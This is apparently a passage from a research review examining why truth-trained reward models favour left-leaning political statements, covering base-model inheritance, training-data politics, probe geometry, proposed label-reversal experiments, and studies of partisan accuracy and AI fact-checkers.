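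They also trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma with the same data and settings. In a run on about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference narrowed only during about the first third of training. In runs on another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to offset the difference, and models built on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after that many pairs. The generated statements, one of the truth datasets, provided only about 1,600 training pairs, so any inherited associations would probably have survived.

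None of this directly concerns left and right. Researchers could test whether reward models inherit a political lean from their base models by repeating the truth training on Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Before training, they would measure how much more probability each base model gives to the left-leaning statements in TwinViews than to the right-leaning ones. If the lean is inherited, base models with a larger difference should produce reward models with a larger gap between their scores for left-leaning and right-leaning statements.

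### The politics of the training text

A base model's political associations presumably come from the text it learned from. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, estimated the political content of that text for three families of open models. They sampled documents from each dataset, left out code and mathematics, and had two language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. These are the results from a version revised in 2026:

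| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia, base model | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, base model | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, base model | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, base model (second stage) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
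| Preference pairs | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

In a test on news articles, the classifier missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance could be larger. But about 94 percent of the documents from the Pile were neutral. If the classifier wrongly labelled 2 percent of those as left-leaning, the mistakes would make up about two fifths of the documents it labelled left-leaning. A separate count, based on the known lean of news outlets, showed an imbalance in the same direction in the other three base-model datasets but didn't cover the Pile.

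Ceron and colleagues also compared the documents with the models' own answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. A dataset's stance on an issue is

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents)/(supporting documents + opposing documents).

The models' stances came from the 239 voting advice statements in Ceron's earlier study of prompt wording. The correlation between the models' stances and those in the datasets averaged 0.88 over seven model-dataset pairs, but each correlation used only eight points, one per issue. For Pythia and the Pile it was 0.66, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93, because Pythia gave many invalid answers.

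Even the high correlations don't show that a model's stances came from its own dataset. The stances in the base-model datasets correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model that matches one dataset will match the others almost as well.

The reward models don't seem to have simply inherited their position on immigration from the base model. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia slightly supported restrictive migration policies, but the truth-trained reward models, which started from smaller versions of Pythia, clearly favoured left-leaning statements on immigration. This is weak evidence against inheritance because Pythia's answers are so erratic.

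A better test would change the base model's politics first. Researchers could train one copy of Pythia further on left-leaning articles and another on right-leaning ones, then train both on the same true and false statements. If the lean is inherited from the base model, the first copy should have the wider gap in favour of the left.

### True statements that resemble left-leaning ones

Truth training might reward some quality that true statements share with left-leaning ones. That quality could be an encyclopaedic or scientific style, since FEVER's claims come from Wikipedia and SciQ's from school science. But a reward model learns only from the differences within each pair, and both statements in a SciQ pair answer the same question in much the same style, so style does little to distinguish the true statement from the false one.

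Familiarity is a more plausible cue, because a reward model could reject odd phrases such as SciQ's "protective energy" without any scientific knowledge. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises a similar concern that classifiers meant to detect truth inside language models may track how coherent or likely a statement is. If Pythia's training text contained more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, left-leaning statements might also be more familiar to it.

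Researchers could check this without training a model by calculating the probability that Pythia assigns to each TwinViews statement, then looking only at pairs with about equal probabilities. If familiarity causes the lean, the gap should mostly disappear in these pairs.

Outside these datasets, there is little direct evidence that true statements resemble left-leaning ones. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) estimated the political lean of statements checked by the American organisation PolitiFact, where negative numbers mean left-leaning. True statements averaged −0.004 and false ones +0.004. The difference is tiny, and it depends on which statements the fact-checkers chose to check.

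To test the effect of style, researchers could write every true and false statement in both an encyclopaedic and a conversational style. They would train one reward model on pairs in which the true statement is always encyclopaedic and the false one conversational, and another on pairs with the styles reversed. If style causes the lean, the second model should lean less to the left than the first, or even lean to the right.

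### Spillover between subjects

Training on one subject can also change what a model writes about others. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on 200 left-leaning economics answers in dry academic prose, and another on 200 right-leaning ones. A separate model then rated the copies' answers on other political subjects from 0 to 1, with higher numbers further left. The left-trained copy's ratings shifted by +0.168 on average and the right-trained copy's by −0.186. In a repeat with Gemma 3 12B, the shifts were only +0.09 and −0.04.

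The effect extended to questions with no political content. Before training, GPT-4.1 picked the option associated with "right" 47 percent of the time when choosing between physical directions, such as left or right and clockwise or anticlockwise. The right-trained copy picked it 54 percent of the time and the left-trained copy 42 percent. The researchers suggest that the model infers what kind of person would write the training answers, then answers other questions as that person would. Training on truth could move Pythia to the left in the same way if it associates people who know a lot of facts with left-wing views.

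The experiment closest to truth training used questions about food safety. Training on accurate answers made GPT-4.1's answers on unrelated subjects, such as parenting and religion, less credulous, while training on pseudoscience made them much more credulous. But the accurate answers caused their largest shift, 0.27, on control questions that should have been unaffected, so part of the change may just be a drier tone. The researchers rated these models on credulity, so the results don't show whether learning science moves a model to the left. In the economics experiment, training on a set of deliberately balanced answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right, so careful, factual training data doesn't always push a model left.

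In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model responsible for this spillover. They trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four small Llama and Qwen models on each of six topics. They then measured how differently each neuron, a small unit of the model, responded in the two versions.

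For each topic, the researchers selected the roughly 5 percent of neurons with the largest differences. About 4.35 percent of the model's neurons were selected for all six topics, which left 0.65 percent for a typical single topic. Because the cutoff fixed the total at 5 percent, the informative result is that almost nine tenths of the neurons selected for one topic were also selected for the other five. When the researchers copied the shared neurons' values from a right-leaning version into the original model, its answers moved to the right across topics. Copying the values of topic-specific neurons mainly affected answers on that topic.

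Freezing the shared neurons during training reduced the spillover. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average error on Zhang and colleagues' measure of unintended shifts fell from 0.63 to 0.42, while freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't reduce it. Zhang and colleagues call this a 20.6 percent fall, which matches the difference between the two numbers, but the relative fall is about a third. When the training topic was science, the error fell only from 0.55 to 0.51, which means that much of the spillover must have come from something other than the shared neurons.

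The truth datasets contained no such partisan answers. If their subject matter caused the lean, facts about science and facts about film directors should have had different effects, but nearly all combinations leaned left. Spillover could still explain this if all four datasets suggest the same kind of well-informed person. Researchers could test this by training on one narrow subject at a time, such as chess rules or chemical elements, and freezing the shared political neurons in half the runs.

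### Internal directions for truth and politics

While a language model processes a text, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, with 4,096 at each layer for each token in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Its weights define a direction in the space of all possible lists. The output part of a reward model works in the same way, so its lean depends on geometry:

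reward gap = |w| × D × cos φ.

Here |w| is the size of the reward model's weights, D is the distance between the average left-leaning statement and the average right-leaning one, and φ is the angle between the weights and the line joining those averages. If the directions for truth and politics were perpendicular, the cosine would be zero and training on truth would produce no lean. A small overlap is enough to produce a lean. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096 = 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 would be well above chance even though the angle is 84 degrees.

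Probes can detect both political perspective and truth in language models. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three models to generate statements in the voices of 552 American politicians and trained probes to predict the politicians' DW-NOMINATE scores. The best probes' predictions had rank correlations of about 0.85 with the scores of politicians left out of the training. The same probes predicted the slant of news outlets.

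Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained a probe on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The probe scored a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one 94.5 percent of the time. When Tam removed the probe's direction from Llama 3.1 8B's activations, some of the model's texts became neutral but others stayed partisan. For example, it continued "Medicare for All would" with a conservative criticism. The model therefore probably represents politics along more than one direction.

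*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth probes trained on simple affirmative statements, using a model's early layers, misclassified almost all negated statements. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the directions for ordinary truth and for sycophantic lying (telling users what they want to hear) are closer together in base models than in chat models. Results from chat models may therefore not apply to Pythia, which is a base model.

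*Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) is the most direct test of an overlap. The researchers trained three kinds of truth probe on Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs of true and false statements based on uncontroversial Wikipedia articles. They applied the probes to 360 statements on 12 controversial topics, and expected liberals to endorse half of the statements and conservatives the other half. When the model had no special instructions, one probe gave the typical liberal statement an 86 percent probability of being true, and another gave it 68 percent.

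Training probes on Llama is close to truth training in which only the output part of the model changes. A left lean appeared even though Llama's internal parameters stayed fixed, so producing one doesn't require retraining the whole model. But topics such as election fraud and climate change involve many factual claims, and the probes may have been right about some of them. Llama had also gone through post-training, which may have made it more left-leaning.

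The overlap also depends on context. When Kozlowski and colleagues told the model to respond as a conservative Republican, all three probes put the probability that the typical liberal statement was true well below 50 percent, though they remained accurate on most ordinary facts. They also placed 9,493 common words on a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis. Without instructions, the two positions were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Under the liberal instruction, words closer to "liberal" also tended to be closer to "good" (a correlation of 0.75), and under the conservative instruction, words closer to "conservative" did (0.79).

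So the model doesn't seem to have one fixed connection between politics and positive qualities. The lean may not be specific to truth, either. Kozlowski and colleagues trained similar probes to separate morally acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, and the probes classified nearly all liberal positions as acceptable. If Pythia behaves similarly, training it on everyday morality might also produce a left lean.

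Researchers could look for overlap between truth and political leaning in Pythia by training a probe for each before any reward training and measuring the angle between the two probes. They could then remove several political directions from the model's activations and train only the output layer on true and false statements. If shared directions cause the left lean, the lean should shrink as researchers remove more political directions.

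### Training on true, reversed and shuffled labels

The most useful experiment still to be done would train the same base model on correct, reversed and shuffled labels. All three runs should start from the same output weights, because otherwise the reversed labels are uninformative.

Output weights usually start as random values that are as likely to be positive as negative. Suppose one run has correct labels, and another has reversed labels and the opposite sign on every starting output weight. If *r* is the first model's score for a statement, the second model's score starts at *r′* = −*r*. The loss depends only on the preferred statement's score minus the rejected one's, and this is the same in both runs:

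*r*(true) − *r*(false) = *r′*(false) − *r′*(true).

If nothing else differs, every training step preserves this symmetry, and the two models finish with exactly opposite scores. Averaged over many random starts, reversing the labels must therefore reverse the lean, whatever caused it, and shuffling the labels must produce no lean.

Neither the base model nor the wording of TwinViews can then produce a consistent lean on its own. They can matter only in combination with what the labels teach or with a particular set of starting weights. If Fulay and colleagues started all their runs with a given size of model from the same output weights, their 12 combinations contain only three independent starts, which would all favour the left by chance one time in eight.

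With the same starting weights in all three runs, the explanations make these predictions:

| Cause of the lean | Correct labels | Reversed labels | Shuffled labels | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and starting weights, whatever the labels | Left | Left | Left | Repeat with new starting weights |
| Associations with truth inherited from the base model | Left | Right | Little or none | Use other base models |
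| Familiarity or style | Left | Right | Little or none | Match probabilities, swap styles |
| Spillover from the training subjects | Left | Right | Little or none | Change the subject, freeze political neurons |
| Shared directions for truth and politics | Left | Right | Little or none | Remove political directions |

A model trained on shuffled labels may learn very little and give all statements similar scores, so the raw gap between its scores for left- and right-leaning statements could be small even if it consistently favours one side. Researchers should therefore also compare how often the left-leaning statement in a TwinViews pair scores higher. They need to report accuracy on held-out statements too, because a model trained on reversed labels provides little evidence about the effect of training on truth if it hasn't learned to prefer falsehoods.

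If reversing the labels also reverses the lean, four of the explanations in the table remain possible, and more than one could be true. For example, Pythia could have learned a connection between truth and politics from the Pile and stored it as overlapping directions. A reversal would also be consistent with more of the left-leaning statements being true, which changing the labels on facts about planets and film directors can't rule out.

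## Whether true statements favour one side of politics

If more of the left-leaning than the right-leaning statements in TwinViews are true, a reward model that had learned to recognise truth would correctly score the left-leaning ones higher. But this could explain the left lean only for statements that can be true or false, and many political statements can't be, or can be only in part.

### Facts, values and mixtures

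A factual claim describes how the world is, was or will be, so evidence can count for or against it. A value judgement is about what is good, fair or required of people. Many political statements mix the two by recommending a policy and giving a reason to think it will work. The table sorts six of the nine TwinViews pairs that Fulay and colleagues print, mostly in shortened form:

| Topic | Left-leaning statement | Right-leaning statement | What evidence could settle |
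|---|---|---|---|
| Clean energy | "Investing in clean energy technologies will create jobs" and make the future more sustainable | Subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money | Most of both statements, though not what counts as waste |
| Basic income | It is necessary to address inequality and give everyone financial security | It discourages work and creates dependency | Whether people work less, and whether other policies would do as much |
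| Regulation | Increase it to protect consumers and the environment | Reduce it to promote innovation and growth | The effects, but not how much growth is worth giving up for safety |
| Police | Reform is necessary to address systemic racism and excessive force | Police should have more power to maintain order | How common excessive force is and what reduces crime, but not how to weigh them |
| Abortion | A woman should have the right to choose | It should be illegal and count as taking a human life | How a fetus develops, but not what protection it deserves |
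| Marriage | LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights as anyone else | Only a man and a woman should marry, and LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values | Almost nothing |

Of the 18 statements in the nine pairs, 13 recommend something, either with "should" or with an instruction such as "reduce regulations". And the two statements in a pair don't always contradict each other. A clean energy subsidy can both create jobs and distort the market, and then a perfect judge of truth would have no reason to prefer one statement over the other.

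A reward model that has learned to recognise truth should score a statement by how likely it is to be true. Employment figures can make the claim about clean energy jobs more or less likely to be true. Facts alone can't show who should be allowed to marry, because a conclusion about what people should do needs at least one premise about what matters, as David Hume argued in the eighteenth century. Even if moral judgements can be true or false, as some philosophers think, a reward model couldn't have learned moral truths from the truth datasets, which contain facts about planets and film directors.

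Evidence can properly change the score of a mixed statement, but by how much depends on values. Suppose a higher minimum wage would give 1,000 workers an extra $2,000 a year each, or $2 million in total, but 20 people would lose their jobs. Someone who thinks a lost job is as bad as losing $50,000 would put the harm at $1 million and support the increase, while someone who thinks it is as bad as losing $150,000 would put the harm at $3 million and oppose it. If research then showed that 100 people would lose their jobs, both would oppose the increase.

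If the models leaned left because left-leaning statements are more often true, the gap should be widest on factual disputes. But the truth-trained models' widest left-leaning gap was on labour unions, and their gap on climate change was small. A better test would be to have Democrats and Republicans label each TwinViews statement as factual, evaluative or mixed, and then compare the gaps across those categories. Recognising facts couldn't explain a gap on purely evaluative statements.

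### From reward scores to "the facts favour the left"

To conclude from the truth-training experiment that the facts favour the left, one needs six premises, and each is open to objection:

1. Truth-trained reward models score left-leaning statements higher. Nearly all did, but they shared one family of base models and one set of political statements.
2. They do so because they learned to prefer truth. Without runs on reversed labels, the lean could also come from the base model and the starting weights.
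3. What they learned about everyday facts also picks out true political statements. Fulay and colleagues report no test on political claims with known answers, which fact-checkers' archives could supply.
4. The political statements can be true or false. Most of the printed ones are recommendations.
5. The statements fairly represent what each side believes about the world. GPT-3.5 wrote them, and nobody drew them from what politicians or voters actually claim.
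6. If more of one side's claims are true, the facts support its policies. But a count gives a trivial claim the same weight as a decisive one, and facts support a policy only in combination with values.

Even if the argument fails, other evidence could support its conclusion. But the fifth premise is a problem for any attempt to count the facts on each side.

### Which facts enter a dataset

Researchers cannot draw a random sample of political facts because no complete list of them exists. One set of accurate statements could mostly please the left (for example, that immigrants in the United States go to prison at lower rates than people born there), and another could mostly please the right (for example, that rent control tends to reduce the supply of rental housing). A reward model trained on either set could learn to associate truth with one side, even though every label was correct.

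Researchers can choose equal numbers of falsehoods about each side. *Social media’s contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections* measured belief in eight falsehoods from the 2012 campaign, four about Barack Obama and four about Mitt Romney. This is a reasonable way to compare how people respond to falsehoods about each side, but it can't show whether falsehoods about one side are more common.

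Researchers can also rely on fact-checkers' judgments. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) used a dataset of American politicians' statements rated by PolitiFact, keeping only those rated simply true or false. Among these, 62 percent of Republican statements were rated false (1,299 of 2,107), compared with 44 percent of Democratic ones (633 of 1,440).

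Fact-checkers don't pick statements at random, so these figures don't show how often each party's politicians are wrong. Suppose each party makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and fact-checkers examine 50 true claims from each. If they also examine 50 false claims from one party but only 25 from the other, they will rate as false 50 percent of the claims they check from the first party and 33 percent from the second, even though the parties are equally accurate and every rating is correct.

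### What Americans believe

In a study published in Science Advances in 2021, Garrett and Bond chose claims by how widely people had shared them. Every two weeks for six months in 2019, they collected the 5,000 news stories with the most engagement on Facebook and Twitter and picked 10 true and 10 false political claims from the most viral ones. A panel that began with 1,204 Americans then rated the claims from "definitely true" to "definitely false". For each claim, five Democrats and five Republicans also judged which party it would help if it were true. These are the percentages, with the last column calculated from the other two:

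| | Helped the left | Helped the right | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 true claims | 65.0% | 10.0% | 25.0% |
| 120 false claims | 23.3% | 45.8% | 30.8% |

Of the claims that helped the left, 74 percent were true, compared with 18 percent of those that helped the right. These figures depend on the decision to pick equal numbers of true and false claims. If nine in ten viral political claims had been true, with true claims and false claims each dividing between left and right as before, the figures would have been 96 and 66 percent.

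A true statement can also help a party without supporting its policies. An accurate report of a Republican official's misconduct helps Democrats, but it isn't evidence about the effects of tax cuts. Garrett and Bond note that many of the claims were about partisan figures. They suspect that Donald Trump, then president, and foreign propaganda were partly responsible for the excess of falsehoods that helped the right. They leave open how much the pattern depends on which party is in power.

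Garrett and Bond found that conservatives were worse than liberals at telling true claims from false ones. Respondents did better when more of the true claims helped their own party. As that share rose from 10 to 90 percent, the predicted score rose from 0.63 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Conservatives still did worse after the researchers accounted for which side the claims helped, so the mix of claims explains only part of the difference.

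### Equal bias with unequal accuracy

Conservatives could be less accurate without being more biased. Suppose liberals and conservatives can't tell truth from falsehood, and each believes 70 percent of the claims that help their side and 40 percent of those that help the other. With the mix of partisan claims in Garrett and Bond's study, liberals would believe 66 percent of the true claims and 50 percent of the false ones, while conservatives would believe 44 percent and 60 percent.

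Experiments can measure bias separately by testing whether people judge the same information, such as a study, differently when it supports their political views than when it contradicts them. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 51 such experiments with more than 18,000 participants. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, which was not a significant difference.

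Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected that the experiments were of a kind likely to find equal bias, and that they measured reasonable updating of beliefs instead of bias. Someone with good grounds for a belief should be more suspicious of a study that contradicts it. In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), Ditto's team answered the first objection by noting that the experiments covered many of the central issues in current politics. The second objection is harder to dismiss, because an experiment that changes only the conclusion of a study doesn't show whether a participant's earlier belief was well founded.

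Surveys can also exaggerate how far partisans disagree about facts. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) notes that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the deficit rose under Bill Clinton, and Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan, though both fell. People may give such answers to praise or criticise a party, even if they don't believe them.

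To test this, the researchers rewarded some participants for correct answers. In the first experiment, each correct answer improved their odds of winning a gift card raffle, according to Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013). Mother Jones' *Using Cash Rewards to Make Partisans Less Partisan* (2013) quotes the working paper, which reports that rewards reduced the gaps between the parties' answers by about 55 percent in one experiment and 60 percent in the other. When participants could also earn money by admitting that they didn't know, the gaps were about 80 percent smaller than without rewards, so most of the apparent disagreement came from party loyalty and guessing.

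Garrett and Bond didn't pay for correct answers, though they cite evidence that partisan cheerleading has little effect in studies like theirs. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* found that motivating people to be accurate closed much of the gap between liberals and conservatives by improving judgements of true headlines. Judgements of false headlines didn't improve, which suggests that people who said they believed falsehoods often did believe them.

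### Who decides what is false

Studies of what people share rely on fact-checkers, journalists and academics to judge the content, and if these judges lean left, they may call more right-wing content false. Republicans in Congress have accused NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, of censoring conservative outlets. But ScienceBlog reports that researchers who studied NewsGuard's ratings in nine countries considered an inherent bias unlikely.

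In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) answered the objection by using other raters. They followed 9,000 Twitter users, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag before the 2020 election and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group, according to the press release *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024).

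The researchers had eight professional fact-checkers, and then politically balanced groups of ordinary people, rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. By both sets of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing* reports that the difference remained when only Republicans rated the sites.

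Balanced panels are a good answer to the charge that the raters were partisan, but they don't show that any particular article was false. An untrustworthy site can publish accurate stories, and ordinary people may distrust a small site because they haven't heard of it. The users were also unusually active in politics, and David Rand, one of the researchers, warned against applying the result to conservatives in general.

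*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) looked at individual posts on X, formerly Twitter, where users can write a "Community Note" explaining why a post is misleading. X treats a note as helpful only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it well. The study covered 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 and inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts they followed.

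Republicans had written 2.3 times as many of the posts with helpful notes as Democrats had, because users proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republican posts and those notes were 1.54 times as likely to be rated helpful (10.41 percent compared with 6.78 percent). If Democrats had simply been quicker to flag their opponents, Republican posts would have drawn more notes, but a smaller share of those notes should have been rated helpful, because that rating requires agreement across political lines. The gap also wasn't due to Republicans posting more, since Democrats wrote the larger share of posts in a random sample.

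The researchers counted flagged posts, and a post gets a note only if somebody sees it and decides to write one. The count therefore doesn't measure the share of each party's posts that are misleading. It is still hard to attribute a difference this large to biased raters.

These studies make it likely that political falsehoods on American social media in recent years more often came from the right or helped it. They don't show that left-wing positions are more accurate in general, and they don't cover value judgements. But if Pythia's training text included many articles correcting right-wing falsehoods, Pythia could have learned to associate right-wing language with falsehood. Truth training could then have lowered the scores of right-leaning statements that no fact contradicts.

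### Chatbots as fact-checkers

People now ask language models to judge political claims. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied 1,671,841 requests that X users made to Grok and to Perplexity, another AI service with an account on X, between February and September 2025. Both were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, even though Grok shows a weaker political lean in quizzes than most models do.

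The ratings were unreliable. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6 percent of the posts that both rated, and that one called a claim true and the other called it false in 13.6 percent of cases. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0 percent of the time.

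The partisan difference in ratings could have at least three causes. Republicans may post more inaccurate claims. Users may ask about different kinds of post from each side, and users from both parties did ask more often about Republican posts. The services may also doubt a claim because of who posted it. Only the last would be a bias against Republicans, and the data can't separate it from the other two.

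Tests on fact-checkers' archives have similar problems. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. A prompt printed in the study identifies who made each claim, so the model could base its rating partly on the speaker's reputation.

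Differences in accuracy between the parties don't show whether true statements favour one side either. In the PolitiFact data used by *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, a program that called everything false would be right about 62 percent of Republican statements and 44 percent of Democratic ones, without using the party. GPT-4, now an old model, was right about 71 percent of Republican statements and 63 percent of Democratic ones when given only the statements.

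### Changing only the speaker's party

Researchers can isolate the effect of the speaker by showing a model the same claim twice and changing only the speaker's party. The claim is equally true both times, and the choice of posts cannot affect the comparison, so any consistent difference in the ratings must come from the party label. Chen and colleagues used the same design for parliamentary motions.

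Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, had models label political statements as positive, negative or neutral, and found that the labels shifted when they changed the party attached to a statement. People in an earlier experiment had shown this bias only for extreme parties, but the models also showed it for centre-left and centre-right parties. The labels concern tone, so a model with this bias might still judge truth fairly.

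In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) applied the method to judgements of truth. They gave open models PolitiFact claims with invented profiles of the people posting them, and measured the probability that each model would answer "false". They mainly studied the poster's job, but also compared the labels "Proud Democrat" and "Proud Republican" on 552 politically neutral claims.

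Post-training made two models more suspicious of Republicans relative to Democrats, by about 0.8 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B and 2.6 for Tülu 3 70B when the model was nearly undecided. It moved OLMo 2 32B about 1 point in the opposite direction. Llama and Tülu share a base model, so the direction of the shift may depend more on the base model than on the post-training.

These figures measure changes during post-training, so they don't show which party's claims the finished models rate as less credible. Models might also respond more strongly to the label when the claim itself is political. AlDahoul and Zaki tested seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. They varied only the poster's job and a few other details, so their results can't explain why Grok and Perplexity rated Republican posts as less accurate.

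Even if the party label clearly affects a model's judgments, the model is not necessarily reasoning badly. Suppose it has learned from PolitiFact's ratings that 62 percent of Republicans' claims and 44 percent of Democrats' claims are false, and then finds evidence that is four times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, it should put the probability that the claim is false at 29 percent if a Republican made it and 16 percent if a Democrat did. If the evidence is 100 times as likely when the claim is true, these figures fall to 1.6 and 0.8 percent. Baron and Jost raised the same issue about experiments on people.

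A fact-checker still has good reason to ignore the speaker's party. The PolitiFact rates depend on which statements PolitiFact chose to check, and using them penalises a truthful Republican for what other Republicans have said. A model that searches for better evidence will also have less need for the party label.

Swapping labels can't detect every kind of bias. A model might apply a stricter standard of evidence to claims that the right tends to make, but still give each claim the same rating under both labels. To detect this bias, researchers would need pairs of claims that help opposite sides but have equally strong evidence, and people from both parties would have to agree that the evidence is equal.
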